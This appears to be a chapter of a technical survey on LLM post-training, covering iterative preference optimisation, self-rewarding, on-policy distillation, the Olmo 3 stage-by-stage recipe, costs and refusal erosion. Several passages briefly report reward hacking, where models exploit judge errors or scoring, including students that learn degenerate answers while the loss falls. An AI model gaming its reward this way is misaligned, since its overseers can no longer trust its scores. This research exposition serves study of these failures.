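Reasoning problems with known answers can be scored without a reward model. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, starting with Llama 2 70B Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and a program compared the final answers with the answer key. The team then formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen one and an incorrect solution as the rejected one. The loss was DPO plus an SFT term on the chosen solution, the combination that Leng and colleagues later tested.

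One round raised the GSM8K score from 55.6% to 73.1%. SFT on the chosen solutions alone, which corresponds to one round of STaR without hints, reached 65.2%, and DPO without the SFT term reached 61.8%. SFT made the incorrect solutions more probable as well as the correct ones, which may explain its lower score. A second round, with new solutions sampled from the improved model, raised the score to 78.0%, whereas doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%.

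A student's own mistakes may not always be the best rejected answers. Cai and colleagues got better coding results with a smaller model's failures, but they compared sources within a single round of DPO, and their chosen answers came from GPT-4o.

### Judging without an answer key

Most requests to a chat model have no reference answer to check against. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five against written criteria. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then formed a pair for DPO.

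Over two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. It also became slightly better at judging, with its agreement with human rankings of held-out answers rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its average answer more than doubled in length, and the win rates were not corrected for length. Its GSM8K score fell from 60.3 to 57.7. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that such methods do poorly in mathematics and proposes having the model judge each step instead of the whole answer.

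Despite its name, the loop relied on two other models. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on over a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared answers on a validation set to decide when each training run should stop. But the model judged its own answers using only what it had already learned. These judgements can still help, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

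*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which an answer's reward is simply its log-probability under the current model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the model has two possible answers and gives one of them 60% of the time, that share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% after three rounds. This makes the model more consistent, which helps if the more likely answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, the model ends up giving it almost every time.

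*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes POP, a method that gives the judge outside information. The model reads a document, such as a medical article, and writes a question based on it. It then answers the question up to 32 times without the document. With the document in view again, it writes up to five grading criteria and scores each answer from 0 to 2 on each. The best and worst answers form a pair for DPO, unless their lengths differ by more than 100 words. The model has an advantage as judge because it can check the answers against human-written text that it couldn't see when answering.

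| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After SFT on its own reference answers | After POP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500 health questions) | 40.4 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 62.6 |
| IFEval | 70.3 | 70.4 | 72.3 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 50.1 | 45.9 | 53.8 |

The model also had the document in view when it wrote the reference answers in the third column, so access to the text was not enough by itself. The comparison between good and bad answers seems to have mattered. The gains are small, and a model judge graded every test except IFEval. Huang and colleagues ran only one round, so the results don't show whether further rounds would help.

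Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) avoids judging altogether. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, reused a dataset on which their model had already trained. The dataset's answer is always the chosen one, and the current model's answer to the same prompt is the rejected one. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference model and λ in place of β. If training reached its minimum, each round would give

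$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose 80% of the dataset's answers to a question admit uncertainty, but only 20% of the model's do. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 50%, 67% and 74% over three rounds. Once it reaches 80%, the ratio is 1 and the model stops changing, so it can't become better than its dataset.

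Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to the SFT version of Zephyr, using 50,000 of its training prompts. After two rounds, the model had a higher average score on six tests than the released Zephyr, which had been trained on GPT-4's ratings. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset's answers as human, but the conversations came from OpenAI's models. SPIN therefore got more out of a distillation dataset than ordinary SFT had, without adding new information.

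### Why the gains shrink

The table shows the scores after each round of DPO-style training. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Method and test | Source of new information | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative reasoning, GSM8K | Answer key | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Iterative reasoning, ARC-Challenge | Answer key | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
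| Iterative reasoning, MATH | Answer key | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |
| Self-rewarding, AlpacaEval 2 | The model's own judgement | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | – | – |
| SPIN, average of six tests | Existing dataset | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | – | 63.2 |

On GSM8K, the four successive rounds gained 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The test has 1,319 questions, which gives a standard error of about one point, so the fourth round may have added nothing. Only the self-rewarding model kept improving at nearly the same rate each round, but the judge in its test tends to favour longer answers, and the model was learning to write longer answers.

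One cause is a shortage of informative pairs. A problem yields a pair only if the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. If it is right with probability p, the chance that 30 attempts include both is

$$1 - p^{30} - (1-p)^{30}$$

Each preference pair needs one right and one wrong answer to the same question. If each answer has probability p of being right, the chance that 30 sampled answers include both kinds is almost 100% when p is 0.5, but only 26% when p is 0.99. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. Pang and colleagues used the same questions in every round, so new, harder questions might have extended the gains.

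The answers also become less varied, since every round makes the favoured answers more probable. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling randomness in later rounds to get enough incorrect solutions. Higher randomness is less risky with preference pairs than in STaR, because the incorrect solutions serve as rejected answers. However, a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning can still end up as the chosen one.

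Errors in the judge also matter more as the model improves. Suppose a judge misgrades 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. When half of the model's answers are right, 5% of those the judge rejects are correct. When 95% of the model's answers are right, half of the rejected ones are correct, and the pairs built from these correct answers teach the model to avoid good answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes how a fixed judge leads to reward hacking as the model improves, in which the model exploits the judge's errors. It presents Meta-Rewarding as a remedy, where the model also grades its own judgements and trains on pairs of better and worse ones. Because the same model does this extra grading, it can't correct an error that the model makes consistently.

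### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described a more serious failure. They trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and the text became narrower and less accurate with each generation. Rare material disappears first. If a fact occurs in one document in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 documents will miss it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Small errors also accumulate across generations.

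*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse depends on discarding earlier data. Collapse did not occur when each generation trained on the original human data plus all the synthetic data produced so far. The original text becomes a smaller share of the total, but its rare facts remain available. Lambert goes further and calls collapse an outdated worry. In his view, it mostly affects a single model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, and developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality.

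This reply is convincing for the extreme version of the problem, but the evidence for filtering comes from other work, as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* left human filtering of the generated data to future research. Filtering removes errors but doesn't restore lost variety, so repeated training with a perfect answer key can still produce a model that solves every problem in the same way.

A milder form of the problem can appear within a single round. *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports training Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers to the Tülu 3 prompts. The model's score on instruction following fell at every practical learning rate, even though such data should on average leave a model unchanged. According to the company, each small batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution, so training on it shifts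 the model slightly and makes the remaining data off-policy.

### On-policy distillation

A right-or-wrong check gives very little information about a long answer. It doesn't show where a solution of 5,000 tokens went wrong. On-policy distillation combines the student's own attempts with feedback on every token. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and calculates how probable it would have made each token. The loss is the KL divergence between the two models at every position in the student's text:

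$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here π_θ is the student and π_T is the teacher. SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the teacher's text, which pushes the student to assign probability to everything the teacher might write. This objective averages over the student's own text instead, and penalises the student only where it writes something to which the teacher assigns low probability, so the student can learn just one of the teacher's ways of answering.

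In practice, Thinking Machines scores only the tokens the student wrote. Each token's score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +1.4, and the token becomes more likely.

One of the company's examples is a trick question about how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning and hardly penalised the final answer, which followed from that reasoning.

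For the main experiment, the company first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts 3 examples, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would have required about 2 million examples and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the teacher had to write the examples first. The work followed an earlier comparison by the Qwen team, also with an 8-billion-parameter model:

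| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

The Qwen comparison is the stronger evidence because it measured both alternatives. The figures of 9 and 30 depend on extending a trend line to five times the data, and 10 points on the AIME is only three problems. Both comparisons also leave out the computation used to create the teacher. In a further test, the company improved a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result into the original model with 50 to 100 times less computation. The reinforcement learning still had to be done first, so distillation saves computation when another model already has the skill.

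The method can also restore skills that a model has lost. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the IFEval score to 83% and the score on company questions to 41%. A small company could use these two steps to add its own knowledge to a downloaded model.

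Song and Zheng describe earlier work in which the divergence kept falling while the student learned to write repetitive, very short or meaningless answers, until the researchers added safeguards. Thinking Machines therefore goes too far when it calls the loss "unhackable" and argues that a low divergence always means the behaviour is likely under the teacher. A low score also shows only that a token was bad, not which token would have been better, so a student that almost never writes the right one gets little help. That is a reason to start with SFT on the teacher's answers, as both projects did.

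On-policy distillation limits the choice of teacher more than ordinary distillation does. SFT needs only the teacher's text, which anyone can buy from a closed model's provider if its terms allow it. On-policy distillation needs the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the student's text, which a developer can always calculate after downloading the teacher. The two models usually also have to share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "unhappy" whole and the other splits it into "un" and "happy", the models' probabilities are for different pieces of text. Song and Zheng review ways around this, but the results are uneven. In one coding experiment, even an exact conversion between tokenizers ruined the student's indentation until the researchers excluded spaces from the loss.

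A group with a Qwen student will therefore usually choose a Qwen teacher, even if a closed model is stronger. This favours open-weight families with many sizes, since the same developer supplies both the teacher and the student. A developer can also combine several specialist teachers in this way.

### A model that teaches itself with a hint

When no suitable teacher exists, a model can act as its own teacher if it has extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, the student answers a question normally. A copy of the model is then given that answer along with information the student didn't have, such as a worked solution. The student is trained to match the copy's token probabilities, so it learns to answer as it would have with that information. STaR's hints also give the model extra information, but the model uses them to write new reasoning for SFT rather than to reassess an existing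 attempt.

Song and Zheng describe several versions. OPSD gives the teacher copy a reference solution, SDFT gives it an expert's demonstration, and SDPO gives it feedback on the attempt, such as an error message from a failed program. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, used the idea to train Composer 2.5 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. Cursor then trained the model towards the continuation it produced with the hint.

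How well the method works depends on how well the model can use the extra information. In a test on scientific material, SDFT generally did better than SFT, but it did worse with the smallest model, probably because that model could not make much use of the demonstrations. In one comparison, hiding part of the reference solution from the teacher copy worked better than revealing all of it. A student that has begun a different solution may gain little from a teacher that follows the reference too closely.

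## What each stage of a complete open recipe adds

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time. A complete recipe runs several methods in a row, and a later stage can reduce or erase a gain measured in isolation. Ai2 releases a copy of its models after every stage, so outsiders can measure what each stage contributed.

### The Tülu 3 sequence

Open recipes such as Zephyr stopped after SFT and DPO. In November 2024 *Tülu 3* added RLVR, which uses the result of a program's check as the reward. The sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR became a template for later open projects. The RLVR prompts were narrow, coming from GSM8K, MATH and a set of requests with constraints that a program can check.

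The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 65.1 over twelve tests, compared with 62.9 for Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1. At 70 billion parameters the averages were 76.2 and 74.1. All of the larger model's lead came from AlpacaEval 2, where it was ahead by 16.4 points, and safety, where it was ahead by 11.8. Meta's version was very slightly better on the other ten tests combined. Ai2 had therefore matched Meta's post-training on most skills and beaten it on chat and refusals. The base model still mattered a great deal, as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 66.5, more than the smaller Tülu 3.

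### RLVR and the group-relative update

A reward of 1 for a correct answer means little by itself, because the model may solve that problem every time. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, therefore compares each reward with a simple average, which replaces the prediction from PPO's critic. The model answers the same prompt G times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean:

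$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem and three are right. If a right solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.375, so each right solution has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training makes every token of the right solutions more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is +0.875. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

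Ettinger and colleagues used a modified version of GRPO for Olmo 3. Leaving out one small correction factor, it maximises

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

Here ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping removes the gain from moving that probability too far in one update. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection that retrained Olmo 3 7B on Ai2's published data, sets the two bounds to 0.2 and 0.272. With those values, if a token started at a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rising once that probability increases to about 0.127 in a right answer or falls to 0.08 in a wrong one.

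Two of the changes correct biases in the original GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This turns +0.875 into about +2.65 for the problem with one right answer in eight, but +0.5 into only +1 for a problem with four. The division therefore gives extra weight to problems that are very hard or very easy for the model, so Ettinger and colleagues dropped it. The original also averages over the tokens of each answer separately, so each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token wrong answer. They corrected this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group.

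They also left out the KL penalty and reported that training stayed stable. PPO keeps four models in memory, but for problems that a program can check, only the model being trained is then needed, along with many extra copies of it to write answers.

The training set for the Olmo 3 reasoning models has about 105,000 prompts. A program compares final maths answers with the correct ones, runs test cases for code, and checks every constraint for instruction following. About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, where another model, Qwen3 32B, scores each response from 0 to 1, so "verifiable" only loosely describes that part. To avoid wasting effort on easy problems, the team had the 7-billion-parameter model from the DPO stage attempt each prompt eight times and removed those it solved more than five times.

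### Olmo 3 Think, stage by stage

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes a long reasoning trace before answering. Each figure is the mean of three runs. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and IFBench tests whether a model can follow instructions with kinds of constraint that were not in the training data.

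| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 87.4 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.1 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 85.4 |
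| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 60.5 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT, which raised the MATH score from 40.0 to 94.4 and the BIG-Bench Hard score from 63.5 to 84.1. The comparison is rough because the base model answered in a different format, but neither later stage changed any score in the table by nearly as much as SFT changed MATH.

DPO gave its largest gains in coding, chat and competition maths, but lowered both instruction-following scores. RLVR more than reversed those losses, adding 12.3 points on IFEval and 13.3 on IFBench. The IFBench gain is more convincing because the training prompts used the same kinds of constraint as IFEval. RLVR also improved results on logic puzzles, barely changed the LiveCodeBench score, and lowered the AIME 2024 score by three points.

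Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested the same three Olmo 3 checkpoints for comparison in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, which describes a fully open model from the chip company AMD. They found the same fall and rise on IFEval, from 81.9 to 77.3 after DPO and then to 90.4 after RLVR. But MATH rose slightly after DPO, from 94.7 to 95.5, and AIME 2024 stayed at about 75. They also measured most of the coding gain during RLVR, whereas Ettinger and colleagues had measured it during DPO. Averaged over their twelve tests, DPO added 0.5 points and RLVR 2.2. The loss of instruction following after DPO is clear in both teams' results, but the drop on MATH may reflect how Ai2 ran or scored the test, and it is uncertain exactly how much each stage contributed to the gains.

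That loss is odd, because the model that wrote the chosen answers scored higher on IFEval (87.4) than the one that wrote the rejected answers (62.3). The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think also lost 3.3 points, and AMD's model, which trained on the same kind of pairs, lost 4.4. The loss did not appear clearly in Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long traces, whose preference data included judged pairs. A group that copies the reasoning recipe will probably need a later stage to restore instruction following.

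How much each later stage adds also depends on what the model has already learned during SFT. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained no long reasoning traces, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT. DPO raised this to 23.3 and RLVR to 57.9. The reasoning version of the same size, which had learned from long traces during SFT, scored 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after RLVR.

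### Is DPO a better start for RLVR?

RLVR could in principle make DPO unnecessary. To test this, Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, starting once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. They averaged the results over ten tests.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
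| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points by itself and 2.2 points when RLVR followed, so the gains from DPO and RLVR mostly add up. After RLVR, the models with and without DPO scored about the same on skills that RLVR trained directly, such as instruction following, but the DPO model kept its lead on skills that RLVR did little to improve.

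However, these scores come from one run each, and a third of the 2.2-point advantage comes from GPQA, the noisiest test in Ai2's suite. Both models also received the same number of RLVR steps. The model that started from the SFT checkpoint might have caught up with more steps, and it had already come close on AIME 2025. DPO takes so little compute that including it is sensible anyway.

The DPO model's answers were less varied than the SFT model's, a concern because reinforcement learning then has fewer different attempts to choose among. But when Ettinger and colleagues gave each model up to 32 attempts at every AIME problem, the DPO model still solved more problems than the SFT model. This result is relevant to whether post-training can add ability that a base model lacks.

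Other developers use different sequences. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO. Amazon trained Rufus-Air without DPO. Nobody seems to have compared these sequences on the same model and data, so Ai2's is tested but not necessarily the best.

### What a longer run added

The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think had 750 steps of RLVR. After releasing it, Ai2 continued the same run to 2,300 steps on the same prompts and called the result Olmo 3.1 Think.

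| Test | After DPO | 750 steps (Olmo 3) | 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

On AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and IFBench, the extra steps helped more than the first 750 had. Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they ran out of computing time, and they report that scores were still rising. Coding, however, had already levelled off, and the chat score fell back to its value after SFT, erasing the gain from DPO.

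Reinforcement learning on one skill can damage other skills much faster than this. When Ettinger and colleagues trained on instruction following alone, the IFEval score rose and the AlpacaEval score fell. Mixing in the other subjects gave similar IFEval scores and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The mixed run earned less reward on each subject during training than the single-subject runs, but did as well or better on the tests. This suggests that part of the extra reward in the single-subject runs came from exploiting the scoring.

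### Reinforcement learning for agents

Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make up for a much smaller supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 agent trajectories about software bugs, then ran reinforcement learning on about 5,000 tasks. They compared it with another copy trained only with SFT, on 100,000 trajectories.

| Benchmark | 10,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | 100,000 examples, SFT only |
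|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 31.9 | 38.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Average of seven | 27.9 | 27.4 |

The half-point lead is too small to matter, since the average could vary by two points between repeated runs. The model trained on the smaller SFT set and then with reinforcement learning was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks, but seven points behind on fixing real software bugs. Raoof and colleagues argue that lightly trained models benefit more from reinforcement learning. However, their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the 100,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the larger set would have been an even better start.

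They used RLOO, a method closely related to GRPO that compares each attempt with the mean of the other attempts in its group. With three successes in eight attempts, a success gets an advantage of 1 − 2/7, or +0.71, and a failure gets −0.43. These are the GRPO advantages from the earlier example multiplied by 8/7, so the choice between the two formulas probably had little effect.

The choice of tasks had a large effect. Raoof and colleagues ran the same procedure on eight task collections, starting from a model that averaged 15.1% over three benchmarks. Six of the collections left the average within about a point of that. The best collection raised it to 21.7%, although it resembled the benchmarks least. It consisted of short programming puzzles in which the model writes a single Python function and a program tests it. The trained agent stopped looping through repeated searches and learned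 to look around briefly, make a change and submit it. Reinforcement learning without any SFT raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 2.7% to 3.6%, probably because, as with rejection sampling, the model had almost no successes to learn from.

### Newer recipes from 2026

Ai2 announced new software for training large models between September and November 2026, but no successor to Olmo 3. The clearest update to Olmo 3's recipe is AMD's Instella-MoE, from September 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (2.8 billion of 16 billion) for each token. Liu and colleagues pretrained it from scratch but reused Olmo 3's data in every post-training stage, with changes to each.

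The final phase of SFT added 512,000 examples chosen on the basis of the model's mistakes. The model answered a set of questions, a judge explained what had gone wrong in each failure, and a larger model turned these explanations into searches for relevant training examples. The average over eleven tests was 74.4, compared with 72.9 for a random selection of the same size. The searches targeted maths and code, but the largest gain was on IFEval, which tests instruction following, so better targeting may not fully explain the improvement.

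DPO at first made the model worse. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few "experts" and uses a balancing mechanism to keep all the experts in use. When this mechanism was on during DPO, 54% of tokens ended up with a different first-choice expert than before. Switching it off reduced that to 5%, and DPO then improved the model.

The reinforcement learning stage covered only instruction following. It raised IFEval from 77.1 to 84.1 but lowered AIME 2025 from 73.2 to 65.2. Liu and colleagues then returned to the DPO model and used on-policy distillation with two teachers. The instruction-following specialist scored the student's answers to prompts with constraints, and a frozen copy of the DPO model scored everything else. Since the student started as an identical copy, the second teacher had no effect until the student drifted, and then it pulled the student back. The resulting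 model kept most of the specialist's skill, scoring 83.7 on IFEval, and lost nothing on AIME 2025, where it scored 73.4. Ai2 had dealt with the same problem by mixing subjects within one run.

The finished model averaged 73.2 over twelve tests, compared with 72.0 for Olmo 3 Think 7B. After SFT, DPO added 1.1 points and the last two steps together added 0.5.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from Amazon that relies more heavily on reinforcement learning. The recipe is open, but it starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters whose pretraining data are not public. SFT on 9 million public examples comes first, followed by seven reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of agent work and general chat. The team put the stages whose rewards are hardest to cheat first and chat, which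 a judge model scores, last.

SFT alone brought Rufus-Air to 90.8 on AIME 2025, compared with 84.2 for the official post-trained GLM-4.5-Air. The reasoning stage then lowered this to 88.0 but raised GPQA from 68.2 to 73.5. Its largest gain was in instruction following, where IFBench rose from 63.8 to 77.8, compared with 33.6 for the official version. The finished Rufus-Air beat the official version on every reported test except creative writing. Both started from the same base model, so this is good evidence that public data can support post-training as strong as a laboratory's own, at least for a team with Amazon's computing resources.

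### What the stages cost

Ettinger and colleagues published enough detail to estimate the cost of each stage. The dollar figures below all use their rate of $2 per processor-hour, although the agent run used older processors, which are usually cheaper.

| Run | Processors | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, from pretraining to final model | 1,024 | 56 days | $2.75 million |
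| SFT at 32 billion parameters, four learning rates | 1,024 | 36 hours | $74,000 |
| RLVR at 32 billion, first release | 224 | 5 days | $54,000 |
| RLVR at 32 billion, extension to Olmo 3.1 | 224 | 21 days | $226,000 |
| RLVR at 7 billion, with faster software | 40 | 7 days | $13,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for the 8-billion agent | 24 | 46 hours | $2,200 |

Pretraining took 47 of the 56 days. A group that downloads a base model skips this stage, which is the main reason community post-training is possible. The table omits DPO because Ai2 gives no total for it, but testing a full set of learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 processors per run. *WildTrace* reports running DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model with eight processors.

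The estimates exclude the costs of failed experiments, staff and generating the training data. Testing the models during development used another 10 to 20% of the computing budget. Costs can be much higher, as with Rufus-Air, which ran its SFT stage on 512 processors and its reinforcement learning stages on 64 to 256.

Nearly all the expense of RLVR comes from generating answers. In a typical Olmo 3 step, generation took about 1,000 seconds and updating the model took 125. Answers averaged 14,628 tokens but could reach 32,000. Because of this variation, a system that waits for the longest answer in each batch can waste up to 54% of its capacity. Ai2's software starts a new answer as soon as one finishes, and updates the model without waiting for unfinished answers. These changes and other engineering work more than tripled the number of tokens generated per second. An earlier version of the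 7-billion-parameter run took 14 days on 72 processors and cost about $48,000. Better software reduced the cost by more than two-thirds.

### What happens to refusals

On Ai2's safety tests, where higher scores are better, Olmo 3 Think 7B scores 70.7 and OpenThinker3 7B, the model trained on OpenThoughts 3, scores 31.6. The difference arises because OpenThoughts 3 has no refusal examples, while Olmo 3 had safety examples in its SFT data and in about 12,000 of its 200,000 DPO pairs. Most of the effect came from SFT, after which Olmo 3 Think 7B already scored 65.8.

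OpenThinker3 started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned refusals and scores 73.4 in Ai2's tests. Training on reasoning alone seems to have removed more than half of that score. This agrees with the rise in harmful compliance that Guha and colleagues measured in their student model. None of the training examples encouraged harmful answers. Razin and colleagues found that preference training can weaken refusals too.

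A complete recipe limits the damage but doesn't make safety improve at every stage. Both sizes of Olmo 3 Instruct finished with slightly lower safety scores than they had after SFT, falling from 89.5 to 87.6 at 7 billion parameters and from 92.1 to 89.5 at 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 during the extended RLVR run, although the prompts had no safety category. The reason for this rise is unclear.

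Adding refusal examples hurts other abilities more in some recipes than in others. When Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 safety examples to a small reasoning mix, the average over nine tests of other abilities rose from 39.2 to 40.9. In a similar experiment for the Instruct model, the average over eight tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0, mostly because the coding score dropped from 23.2 to 14.0. A group that fine-tunes someone else's chat model on a single skill therefore needs to test both refusals and the skill before and after training.

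## What post-training cannot add to a base model

Post-training raised the MATH score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think from 40.0 to about 95. The model may now solve problems it could never have solved before, or it may regularly solve problems it used to solve once in fifty attempts. The difference matters to a small team, which can make a rare success common using only the model's own samples and a program that checks them. An ability the base model lacks has to come from elsewhere, such as a stronger teacher or more pretraining.

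### Rare answers and impossible ones

Researchers try to tell the two cases apart by giving a model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a single answer is right with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model's pass@k on a test is the average over all the problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them 2% of the time. Post-training raises the solve rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%. Average pass@100 falls from about 87% to 50%, because the post-trained model almost always solves the first problem within 100 attempts and never solves the second. The base model has the higher average pass@k from 35 attempts onwards.

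RLVR can cause this kind of loss without penalising a correct answer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92.3% of the time. The model learns nothing from such a group, but updates for easier problems still change the same parameters, so the model can lose its rare correct solution before training has rewarded it.

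No amount of sampling can show that a success rate is exactly zero. If n attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is roughly 5% after 64 attempts and 0.3% after 1,000. In practice, "impossible" means that successes are too rare to find in the number of attempts a developer can run.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The table shows one of their training runs, in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on 2,000 competition maths problems and then attempted 821 others.

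| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
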